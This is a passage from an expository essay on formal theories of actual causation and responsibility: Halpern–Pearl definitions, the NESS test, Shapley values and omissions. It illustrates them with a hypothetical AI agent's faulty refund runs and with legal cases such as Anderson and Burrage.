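| Updated (2005) | any | outcome survives any selection of them | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified (2015) | actual values only | none | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The labels in the last column come from computational complexity theory. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it takes to find one. Deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. The proposed solution here is a witness, which a computer can check by solving the equations once. For a set of events, one must also show that no smaller set qualifies, and the class D₁ᴾ covers the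 two questions together. Deciding causation is harder under the earlier versions because even checking a proposed witness requires testing many selections of the remaining variables.

In run 3 the search is trivial. To test R, the reviewer can hold fixed any combination of A, C and D. That gives eight sets, and all four that include D show that R is a cause. With 30 other variables there would be more than a billion sets. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* samples many sets instead of searching for one that succeeds, and scores each candidate cause by the average difference it makes. Under stated conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. Sampling can still miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal. In the framework's own benchmark, as in run 3, adding variables to a successful set never made it fail, so looking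 only at small sets reduced accuracy very little.

### Which variables belong in the model?

Suppose a reviewer thinks D is unnecessary. Because D = A and not R, "D or R" is true exactly when "A or R" is. The reviewer can therefore delete D and write F = (A or R) and C. The shorter model predicts the same refund for every combination of slips.

It gives a different result for run 3. No fact that the reviewer can hold fixed now makes the refund depend on R alone. Setting R to 0 leaves F = (1 or 0) and 1, which is 1, and setting only A to 0 also leaves F at 1. Changing both prevents the failure, so A and R are now a joint cause, and each is only part of it. Run 2 has the same structure. The policy error in run 3, previously irrelevant, is now part of a cause, although the run itself has not changed.

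Halpern discusses the same effect in the example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started alone. In the simplest model, the two are a joint cause. If we add a variable for "match but no lightning" and say the fire occurs if either that variable or the lightning is true, the lightning becomes the cause and the match is no longer even part of a cause. He argues that this result is desirable, since a modeler who includes such a variable evidently cares whether the fire was due to lightning.

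That defense gives the modeler a lot of freedom. Halpern's added variable has the same form as D, with the lightning replacing the overwriting and the match replacing the policy. A reviewer who preferred to blame the policy could instead define E = (R and not A) and write F = (A or E) and C. This model also predicts every refund correctly, but under it A is a cause and R is not.

Still, there is a better reason to include D in the model than E. D describes something the reviewer can confirm from the log, namely whether the figure from the policy went to the payment system. E would have to mean something like "the figure written at step 5 goes forward", but then its equation is false, because in run 3 that figure did go forward and E is 0. The equation is true only if E is shorthand for "the agent overwrote the figure and had not read the outdated policy", which isn't a separate event. The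 reviewer should therefore add variables for things that happened between the error and the outcome, and check each against the record. This rule settles run 3, but not cases where the record doesn't show what happened in between.

The verdict also depends on which values each variable can take. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is a but-for cause of Bob's death, and Jane's is not part of any cause under the 2015 version. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob would have lived only if both women had acted differently, so Jane's half dose becomes part of a joint cause, even though Bob swallowed the same poison in both cases. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's causal status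 should depend on options that Julie didn't take. Reviewers of agents face the same problem when they list the possible replacements for a step, because adding a replacement for one step can mean that another step no longer counts as part of a cause.

### Switches, and stories that share their equations

In another well-known case, an engineer flips a switch so that an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives exactly as it would have done otherwise. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. The verdict of the definition depends on how the modeler describes the tracks:

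| What the model records about the tracks | Original and updated versions | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| which track the train takes | not a cause | not a cause |
| whether each track is blocked | cause | not a cause |
| whether the train travels on each track | cause | cause |

In the last model, we hold fixed that the train did not travel on the left track and then undo the flip. The train is now on neither track, so it never arrives. Halpern replies that a train that ignores its switch is less normal than what really happened, and that we should use the ranking in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) to disregard such imagined situations.

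Run 3 is uncomfortably close to this case. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, compares the switch with a standard story of preemption. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The supervisor shoots if he is ready and the trainee does not shoot, which has the same form as D = A and not R. In the switch story, the train takes the left track if the engineer does not flip the switch. The equations differ only in that the assassin story has an extra variable for whether the supervisor is ready. If a reviewer treats the outdated policy as part of the background, the equation for D becomes D = not R, and run 3 has the same equations as the switch. Someone could then argue that the overwriting merely changed how a wrong refund came about, as the switch merely changes which track the train takes.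 R is a cause under Halpern's definition whether or not the policy is treated as background.

Describing the outcome more precisely helps here. The train arrives at the same time and in the same manner on either track, but the two wrong figures presumably differ. If the question is why the customer received that particular amount, the overwriting is an ordinary but-for cause and the policy error isn't. If the two figures were the same, step 5 would look much more like the switch.

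People can also judge two stories differently even when the stories have the same equations, which *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) describes as a problem of isomorphic models. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. Either the antidote or the absence of poison was enough for the victim to survive, just as either the lightning or the match was enough to burn the forest. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, but are much more willing to say that the lightning caused the fire. A definition that uses only equations and actual values must treat the two alike. The 2015 version makes the antidote part of a joint cause, together with the assassin's change of heart.

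The usual reply is again to add a ranking of what is normal. An extra variable can sometimes solve the problem without a ranking. Suppose the model records whether the antidote neutralized any poison, which it did not. With that fact held fixed, the victim dies if the assassin uses the poison. The assassin's restraint is then a cause by itself, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause. No similar variable distinguishes the lightning from the match when both set the forest alight. The same question arises with refunds when an agent makes no mistakes and runs the check anyway, since either would have been enough for a correct payment.

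### Actions that respond to other actions

Holding an action fixed is more doubtful when that action was a response to the one under test. Halpern gives a second antidote story, in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Under all three versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim dies if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote. Halpern grants that this seems wrong and relies on normality to correct it.

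*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which taking normality into account does not fix the definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under the 2015 version, the bodyguard's choice was a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result. If we disregard the less normal situations, in which poison and antidote end up in the same drink, nothing counts as a cause of the death, not even the poisoning.

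Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two requirements. First, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined run. Second, the cause and the facts held fixed must together contain nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's choice fails the second requirement, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. The researchers' own definition starts with a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. The actions in this set for which the agent's information stays the same form the cause, and the rest become background conditions.

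They compared this definition with the but-for test (applied to sets of actions) and Halpern's 2015 version in a card game called Goofspiel, which they adapted for two teams of two. In each round a prize card comes up, every player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize card's points. One team followed fixed rules and the other played partly at random. For each game length from four to eight rounds, the researchers took 50 games that the rule-following team had failed to win. They then searched for combinations of up to four moves, each either changed or held fixed, that would have given that team a win.

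Even in a simple game, a five-round draw in which every player always matched the prize, their definition gave 19 pairings of a cause with a set of background conditions, although the team had made only ten moves. In most of the six-round games, where the team made 12 moves, Halpern's version included at least two moves in causes that the information requirement would exclude, and the but-for test included at least three. Halpern's version also gave four or more causes that broke the requirement of having nothing unnecessary, in games that mostly had at least 13 causes. In the most extreme cases, correcting for these changed the players' shares of responsibility by a total of 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method.

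These counts measure disagreement with two requirements that the new definition meets by design, so they can't show which definition is right. Triantafyllou and colleagues also allowed only actions to be held fixed in the comparison. That rules out D, which records where a figure went and which decided run 3 under Halpern's definition. If D can't be held fixed, Halpern's definition makes A and R a joint cause.

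Their own definition does worse on run 3. Apart from the skipped check, the smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the failure is A and R together. If the agent had read the current policy, it would have had different information at step 5, so R becomes a background condition and A alone is the cause. The definition therefore doesn't count the overwriting as a cause, even though it supplied the amount that the customer received. Considering why an agent acted is sensible when one action provokes another, but here it excludes the action that set the shop's payment.

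Their method also assumed that the researchers knew every agent's policy and all the outside circumstances. A follow-up, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), replaced exhaustive search with a guided search that tries promising changes first. On three card games, the guided search nearly always beat random and brute-force search given the same amount of computing. When the outside circumstances were uncertain, the researchers had to average over possibilities, and sometimes no amount of computing gave a good estimate. A real agent's log rarely contains enough information to determine those circumstances.

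### Is there one right definition?

Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition of actual cause is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. Most researchers have tested definitions on stories like the ones above, with disappointing results. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers argues that this method cannot produce a consensus. He combined six definitions of when conditions are sufficient for an outcome with two definitions of when one of them is necessary, and chose the best of the twelve resulting definitions of causation. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), he set aside intuitions about examples and derived a definition from the purpose it could serve in communicating and learning a causal model. Its results are almost identical to those of his earlier definition. This agreement is mildly encouraging,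 but it would be more so if someone else had derived the second definition.

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions in seven papers, the latest in 2025. To apply the seventh, one starts from a partial description that leaves open whether the cause and the effect occurred, adds the cause, and checks whether the effect follows. The definition does not refer to what would have happened without the cause. They present it as a rival both to counterfactual accounts such as Halpern's and to regularity accounts, on which a cause belongs to a smallest set of actual conditions that guarantees the effect. Beckers proved in 2026 that the seventh definition agrees in every model with their fifth, which they had presented as a regularity account. He also found an equivalent version that does refer to what would have happened without the cause. The supposed rivalry between the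 three approaches therefore gives no reason to prefer the seventh definition.

Beckers also objects that Andreas and Günther have changed their minds about the examples. Their early papers distinguished the trainee assassin from the railway switch by the structure of the equations. Their more recent ones rely on whether the background facts depart from a default or break a norm. Beckers tests the newer approach with a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The equations are the same as for the assassins, but the supervisor's readiness now conforms to a moral norm, so the recent definitions imply that the trainee did not cause the patient's survival. He concludes that intuitions can't serve as fixed data when their own defenders have revised them. The same applies to Halpern's examples, including some that favor Halpern's definition.

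Other accounts start from sequences of actions instead of structural equations. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, extend one such account to quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of a reactor core. In that account, the primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true, provided that no later action made it false again. Earlier actions that made the primary cause possible, or allowed it to have its effect, count as indirect causes.

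This is an attractive way to read a log, but in run 3 the primary cause depends on which effect the reviewer asks about. If the effect is "the shop has paid a wrong refund", the primary cause is the payment. If it is "the agent's current figure is wrong", the primary cause is the action that first wrote down the policy's figure, because the agent's figure was never right again. The overwriting is the primary cause only if the reviewer asks about the particular amount.

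It may be a mistake to look for a single definition. In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (2024), Enno Fischer argues that we need separate concepts of total, path-changing and contributing causes. He claims that this distinction explains people's intuitions about three difficult thought experiments, and that it is more useful if the purpose of causal concepts is to guide action. The practical argument seems stronger for anyone reviewing an agent. In run 3, a developer who wants to prevent all wrong refunds should make the check required, while one who wants to know where this customer's figure came from should look at step 5. The outdated policy did not cause this wrong refund on Halpern's definition, but it is still in the folder and could easily cause the next one.

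## What if two errors were each enough?

In run 2 the agent read an outdated policy (A), opened the wrong order (B) and skipped the required check (C). If the later errors are left as recorded, only C counts as a cause under the but-for test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that two or more events are each enough for the outcome, so removing just one of them doesn't change it.

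In run 3, the agent overwrote one wrong figure with another, and the log shows which figure the shop paid. That identifies the overwriting as the step at fault. In run 2, both errors went into the payment, so there is no similar fact to single out either one.

If two employees had made these errors, each could escape blame by arguing that the other's error was enough on its own. H2O's *Causation*, a chapter of an online torts casebook, describes the same problem with two negligent parties. Courts tend not to accept this defense, because nobody would then have to pay for the harm even though both parties were negligent.

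### The merged fires

The best-known American case is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1920), from the Minnesota Supreme Court. The plaintiff alleged that a locomotive had started a fire that spread and destroyed some of the plaintiff's property. The railway blamed other fires of unknown origin, and the trial did not establish which fire or combination of fires had done the damage. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022) explains that the other fire would have caused all the damage by itself, so the railway was not a but-for cause. The court still treated the railway as an actual cause.

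The Wisconsin Supreme Court also held a railway liable for merged fires in *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.* (1927), but said the answer might differ if the second fire had a natural origin. Whether lightning or a careless neighbor started the second fire makes no difference to what the first one did, so a rule that depends on this is about who should pay rather than what caused the damage.

The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements, adopted the *Anderson* approach in its third Restatement of Torts. Under its rule, an act counts as a cause if it would have been a but-for cause without the other acts. Both errors in the refund case therefore count as causes. Without the wrong order, run 2 becomes run 1, in which the outdated policy is a but-for cause. The wrong order would likewise be a but-for cause if the policy had not been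 outdated.

This settles who counts as a cause, but not how much each should pay. Sebok notes in *Damages* that the Restatement addressed that question in a later section on remedies, under which two wrongdoers who simultaneously cause a harm are each liable for all or part of the damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter view of causation in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after taking several drugs, including heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a 20-year minimum sentence if death "results from" the drug a defendant sold. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

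The Supreme Court reversed, holding that "results from" ordinarily requires a but-for cause. Justice Scalia's opinion compares two baseball games in which the visiting team's first batter hits a home run. If the visitors win 1–0, everyone will agree that the victory resulted from the home run. If they win 5–2, readers would be surprised to find that explanation in the newspaper.

The Court expressly left open what to do when two causes are each enough on their own, because there was no evidence that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. *Burrage* is therefore consistent with *Anderson*. But its main argument, about what people ordinarily mean by such words, seems to apply equally to a house in the path of two fires.

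### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to develop a test that covers these cases without a special rule. Under his NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and if the set would not be sufficient without the event.

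In run 2, the outdated policy and the skipped check form a sufficient set. Without the policy error, the set contains only the skipped check, which is not enough to spoil a refund, so the policy error is a cause. The wrong order is a cause for the same reason, because it forms another sufficient set with the skipped check. The skipped check is a cause because both sets need it. The test doesn't require the policy error or the wrong order to be enough by itself, and neither could have spoiled the refund if the agent had run the check.

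The test also counts the home run in the 5–2 game as a cause, because any three of the visitors' five runs were enough to beat the home team's two. Someone who shares the Court's intuition will see this as a defect, though it may only show that the home run was a minor cause.

Halpern's more serious objection is that Wright never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning should not count as a cause of death. Wright answers that the poisoning belongs to a sufficient set only if Pamela was still alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that poisoning the tea and drinking it were already sufficient, since Pamela dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to work. He also asks whether, if we must add that she was alive, we must also add that she was not immune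 and that nobody gave her an antidote.

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers much of this by using structural equations. In his version, C = c is a direct cause of E = e if there are other facts W = w such that:

- C = c and W = w actually hold
- together they are sufficient for E = e
- W = w is not sufficient without C = c

"Sufficient" means that the equation for E gives the value e whatever values the remaining variables take. An event can also be an indirect cause, through a chain of direct causes. Every link in the chain has to hold, and this requirement handles the poisoned tea case if the model has a variable for whether the poison took effect. The same requirement applies in Run 3, where the outdated policy could affect the payment only if its figure went forward (D). The figure did not go forward, so the policy error is not a cause. The modeler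 still has to decide whether to include variables for things like immunity.

Chains create a new difficulty, however. If the agent in run 3 had not overwritten the policy's figure, that figure would have gone forward and the shop would have paid it. By the chain rule, the agent's not overwriting it would be a cause of the wrong refund, even though overwriting it would also have produced a wrong refund. Beckers finds the same result in the story of Suzy and Billy. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle, the NESS test counts Suzy's not throwing as a cause, which Beckers considers unacceptable.

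Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition also compares routes. A fact is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have led to the same outcome by the same route or by part of that route. Leaving the figure alone produces a wrong refund through D, while overwriting it does so directly. He counts a direct route as part of any longer one, so leaving the figure alone is no longer a cause. Overwriting it is still a cause, because leaving it alone would have produced a wrong refund only by the longer route through D. In run 2, all three slips remain causes under this added condition.

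### One joint cause or two separate ones?

The versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition give different results for run 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the reviewer may suppose that the agent opened the right order. The refund then depends on the policy error, so A is a cause. The 2005 version also requires that the refund stay wrong if A remains and B returns, and it does. B is a cause by the same argument, and C is an ordinary but-for cause.

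Under the 2015 version, A and B are a joint cause, because changing one helps only if the other is changed too, and C is a cause by itself.

Halpern sees merit in each result. Under the older versions, each error is a cause, as most people would say. But these versions give the same result for a fire that needed both a match and lightning, so the result doesn't show whether the two causes worked together or were each enough. The 2015 version distinguishes these cases, which seems more useful to a developer, because "A and B jointly" means that fixing only one of them would not have saved this refund.

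As with the forest fire, adding variables can change this verdict. Suppose the model records separately whether the fire came from the match alone, the lightning alone or both. Then the match and the lightning are each a cause, even under the 2015 version, because if we hold the two "alone" variables at their actual value of 0, removing either the match or the lightning prevents the fire.

Something similar happens when the reviewer looks at amounts. Suppose the customer is owed $40, the old policy refunds only 80% of the price, and the wrong order cost $60. The old policy alone would give a refund of $32, the wrong order alone would give $60, and both together give the $48 that the customer received. Correcting either error would have changed the amount, so each is a but-for cause of the $48. However, the customer complained only that the refund was wrong. It would still have been wrong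 if just one error had been corrected, so that outcome is still overdetermined.

Errors can also differ in size. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the case is like run 2. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the 2015 version. The older versions count the smaller one too, if the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Under the law, the smaller polluter would usually count as a contributor, and Halpern doubts that its status should depend on what other amounts the larger one could have dumped. He suggests that a measure of degree would handle the case better.

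### How much responsibility does each error carry?

Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed such a measure in 2004. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. In run 2 the refund already depends on the skipped check, so N is 0 and C has degree 1. The refund depends on the policy error only after we correct the wrong order, which is one change, so A has degree 1/2, as does B.

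The home run in the 5–2 game has degree 1/3, because taking away two other runs would leave the visitors with a one-run lead. In the 1–0 game it has degree 1. The difference between these values preserves the contrast in *Burrage*, while the home run still counts as contributing to the larger win.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a single total among several contributors. To apply it to run 2, start from a run with no slips and add the three slips one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the slip that first makes the refund wrong gets the credit for the failure:

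| Order of adding the slips | Slip that makes the refund wrong |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C gets the credit in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Comparing the two runs makes the difference between the measures clearer:

| Measure | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
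| Degree of responsibility, run 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, run 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, run 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value, run 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility measure how close each slip came to deciding the outcome. They aren't shares of a fixed total, and their sum has no particular meaning. In an election, the degrees for the winner's voters add up to 6 if the vote is 6–5 and to 11/6 if it is 11–0. Shapley values always add up to the whole failure, so a larger share for one slip leaves less for the others.

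This is why the wrong order affects the skipped check's Shapley value but not its degree of responsibility. In run 1, the failure needed both A and C, so each gets a share of 1/2. In run 2, it needed C and either A or B, so C's share rises to 2/3. The shop could use Shapley values to divide the cost of a refund among the teams that maintain the policy folder, the order search and the check. The degree of responsibility is probably better for deciding which steps to examine more closely, since a step's degree doesn't fall merely because other steps were also necessary.

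Shapley values also depend on how finely the reviewer divides the record. Suppose the agent could skip the check only by first passing over it and then dismissing a reminder. If the reviewer counts these as two slips, each gets 5/12, while A and B get 1/12 each. The total share for skipping the check rises from 2/3 to 5/6, although the agent did nothing more. By contrast, each slip has a degree of responsibility of 1, and A and B stay at 1/2.

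Halpern calls the degree of responsibility "naive" and discusses several alternatives. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3. Each can split their votes, but both cast all of them for the winner. The voter with 3 votes has degree 1/2, because changing how the other voter splits the 8 votes could make the 3 votes decisive. The degree would still be 1/2 if the two voters had 1 vote and 1,000 votes. Halpern suggests counting how many of the larger voter's possible changes would make the smaller voter decisive. In the first example, three of the eight possible changes would, so the degree is 3/8.

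Some evidence suggests that people reason in a similar way. Halpern cites a 2010 study by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, who found that people assign responsibility by something like the Chockler–Halpern method. Two years later, with a third colleague, they argued that people consider both how many changes would make an event decisive and how many different ways there are to make it decisive. The counting method could accommodate this. Halpern thinks lawyers would need further experiments before relying on any of these measures.

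### Errors that fail only together

Run 1 differs from a case where two errors are each enough, because the wrong refund required both the outdated policy and the skipped check. If a wrong refund costs the shop $10, correcting either error would have saved the full $10. A reviewer who tests the steps one at a time and adds up the results will count $20 of damage when the shop lost only $10.

In run 2, the same method gives $0 for the policy error, $0 for the wrong order and $10 for the skipped check. The total is now correct, so the reviewer has no warning that the method has left out two errors.

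*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a shop in which an agent must resolve payment problems while messages between the bank, the ledger and other systems arrive late, out of order, twice or not at all. In one episode, the payment processor never received a message saying that a payment had settled, and messages from the bank arrived out of order. The agent kept checking for the payment and then handed the case to someone else, which left the shop $28 worse off. Neither fault alone would have caused the loss, so repairing either one would have saved all $28. The Shapley value assigns $14 of the loss to each fault.

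When chance is involved, some of the harm may be nobody's fault. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so there was a 0.12 chance that both would fail and crash anyway. Mu and Najib use a version of the NESS test to decide who is responsible, then divide the remaining 0.88 by Shapley value. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was better able to prevent the crash. Similarly, if a language-model agent sometimes fails even without an identifiable mistake, a reviewer who divides the whole failure among its steps will blame them partly for bad luck.

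### Finding sets of errors in an agent's run

Most work on agents still looks for one faulty step. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) define a more general target: the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result, allowing for later steps to adapt. In practice they focus on single steps, partly to match the labels in the Who&When benchmark.

Even without that restriction, a search for the smallest set can miss an overdetermined pair. If the later slips in run 2 stay as recorded, the smallest set contains only the skipped check, and the search ends there. Halpern's 2015 definition requires only that a set contain nothing unnecessary, so it also finds the pair of A and B. A reviewer who wants a complete diagnosis should list every such set. The smallest set identifies the quickest repair, but that repair would leave the outdated policy and the faulty order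 search in place.

Sharma tested how much the choice of method matters when the right answer is known. Sharma started with episodes that an agent handled correctly, then added faults that caused a loss. Sharma also added harmless faults, so that a method could not succeed merely by finding something wrong. In 169 episodes one fault caused the loss, in 126 two faults caused it only together, and in 70 either of two faults was enough. In another 180 episodes, the agent lost money without any harmful faults. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so Sharma could repeat an episode exactly with one message repaired.

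| Method | Correct when faults fail only together | Correct when either is enough | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest late or missing message | 13% | 53% | 1.0 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 0% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set whose repair removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The third method's result, which Sharma calls a "minimal sufficient set", is enough to *remove* the loss, whereas a sufficient set in Wright's test is enough to *produce* the outcome. If either of two faults alone produces the loss, both must be repaired to remove it, but if the loss occurs only when both faults are present, repairing either one is enough.

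Single repairs were bound to score 0%, since each leaves the other fault in place. Choosing the earliest bad message scored 53% mostly by luck, because any of several faults could have come first. The number of replays each method needed is more informative. The search for a smallest set needed only 2.3 on average, presumably because it stops as soon as a repair works and most losses needed only one repair. Shapley values took more than 100 times as many replays, which is worthwhile only if someone needs to divide the blame.

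Overdetermination was uncommon when Sharma did not deliberately build it in. Among 320 episodes with losses from message faults, no single repair helped in 5.6%. In 27.8%, the savings from single repairs did not add up to the total loss. These rates come from one simulator, and those in a real payment system could be very different.

Sharma's comparison also included a method that could change only the agent's actions, as Causal Agent Replay and similar tools do. It attributed $114,383.40 of losses to the agent that message faults had caused, because it had no variable for messages and so could not attribute losses to them. A fault's Shapley value can be negative when the fault happens to help. One reckless agent, which shipped goods at the first sign of payment, did slightly better with faulty messages than with perfect ones, because a missing message sometimes stopped it from acting too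 soon.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that avoids replays. A language model reads one recorded run and traces which earlier pieces of information supported each part of the final answer. From this, the method works out which groups of agents were enough to support the answer, then calculates Shapley values. On a medical question-answering task with three agents, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every combination of agents to calculate the values, and the rankings from the two approaches mostly agreed (a rank correlation of 0.814).

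If each slip in run 2 belonged to a different agent, and the language model correctly identified "A and C" and "B and C" as the two groups that were enough, this calculation would also give 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. But the method follows information from one message to the next. The outdated policy and the wrong order would both leave text to follow, while the skipped check, which has the largest share, might leave none.

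## Can a step that was never taken be at fault?

The skipped check (C) passes the but-for test in all three runs of the refund example, and in run 2 it is the only slip that does. It is also the only slip that is a failure to act, which philosophers call an omission. The log has entries for the outdated policy and the wrong order that the agent opened, but "step 6" only marks where the check should have been. Causation normally relates two events, and *Much Ado About Nothing* (2021) points out that it is unclear how something that never happened can be one of them.

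Mary agrees to water Sam's plant while he is away, but she doesn't, and the plant dies. Sam will say that Mary's failure killed the plant, and most people will agree. But Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard note in *Cause by Omission and Norm* (2016) that George Bush didn't water the plant either. If he had, it would have lived, so his failure passes the but-for test just as Mary's does. Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg give a similar case in *Marbles in Inaction* (2017). Billy drives past a crashed car with an unconscious driver, who later dies for lack of medical attention. The but-for test doesn't distinguish Billy from the Queen of England, who also didn't stop to help.

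Another difficulty is that the missing act could have taken many forms. When someone acts, it is usually clear what would have happened if they had not. But if Billy had stopped to help, he might have given competent first aid or been too nervous to be of any use.

The judge in *Barnett* faced both difficulties because the doctor's fault was an omission. Many other doctors did not see the watchmen that morning, but only he was on duty at that hospital. The judge also had to decide what a proper examination would have involved. In the refund example, the modeler settled both questions in advance. The model has a variable for the agent's check but none for the shop's owner, who didn't look at the payment either, and C = 0 stands for a check that catches every mistake.

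### Deny them all, or admit them all?

Some philosophers deny that omissions cause anything. On process theories of causation, a cause passes energy or force to its effect, and someone who stays away from a plant passes nothing to it. Helen Beebee accepts that omissions can appear in causal explanations, so "the plant died because Mary didn't water it" can be true. But she thinks people who call Mary's omission a cause are confusing explanation with causation.

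On this view, the policy error in run 1 would be a cause, while the skipped check would only explain why nothing stopped the payment. A reviewer could keep separate lists of causes and explanations. However, the list of causes would leave out the skipped check, even though making the check compulsory is the only repair that prevents every wrong refund. The distinction also depends on wording. "The agent skipped the check" and "the agent went straight from step 5 to the payment" describe the same part of the run, but the second describes it as an action.

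In 2010, Phillip Wolff and colleagues proposed, as a compromise, that an omission causes an outcome by removing a force that was holding the outcome back. Stephan and colleagues reply that a lack of rain can cause a drought without removing any force. The skipped check seems more like the missing rain, because no check was holding the payment back before the agent skipped it.

The philosopher David Lewis took the opposite view and accepted every such omission as a cause. He held that Bush's failure to water the plant was a cause of its death, but that there is hardly ever any point in saying so. Which omissions are worth mentioning depends on the conversation, so the choice is a matter of pragmatics (the study of how context affects communication).

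Suppose we add variables to the refund model for ten other people at the shop, each of whom could have reviewed the payment and stopped it. In run 1, the wrong refund then depends on the policy error, the skipped check and the ten reviews that didn't happen. Each of these twelve is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/12, so the skipped check's share falls from 1/2 to 1/12 even though nobody acted differently. If one of the ten people is an accountant who never handles refunds, the accountant gets the same share as the agent that ignored its instructions.

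The long list helps someone designing safeguards, because each of the ten people marks a point where the shop could add a review. It does very little to help a reviewer who has to say which step was at fault.

### Omissions that break a norm

In 2005, the philosopher Sarah McGrath proposed an answer between these two. On her account, an omission causes an outcome only if the missing act would have been a "normal" way to prevent it, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. Mary, unlike Bush, was supposed to water the plant. Likewise, the shop required its agent to run the check but did not require the accountant to do anything.

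This gives the expected answer for the refund only if the rule counts for more than frequency in deciding what is normal. The agent skips the check on 80% of its runs, so by frequency the check is not a normal preventer.

McGrath's account also has a philosophical drawback, because it makes causation depend on which rules are in force. Suppose the shop drops its rule on a Monday, and the agent's runs on the Sunday before and the Tuesday after are identical. The log and the equations are the same for both days, yet on McGrath's account the skipped check caused only Sunday's wrong refund. Anyone who follows Wright and Puppe's advice to use causal words only for facts will say that the omission was a cause on both days, and that the rule only gave us a reason to single it out on Sunday. A reviewer who wants a shortlist can use the rule on either view.

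Experiments have tested whether ordinary people think as McGrath does. An early study by Jonathan Livengood and Edouard Machery found no evidence that people regard omissions as causes. Henne and colleagues found that people often do, depending on the norm. In their first experiment, 58 people read about an invented game called Bash Ball. A player named Zach does not tell his teammate Harmon where an opposing player is, and that opponent then knocks Harmon out of the game. When the rules allowed the two to talk, 72% agreed that Zach's silence caused Harmon to go out, compared with 24% when the rules forbade it. The experiment compares an act that teammates would expect with one that would break the rules, so it provides little evidence about people like the accountant, who are neither expected to act nor forbidden to.

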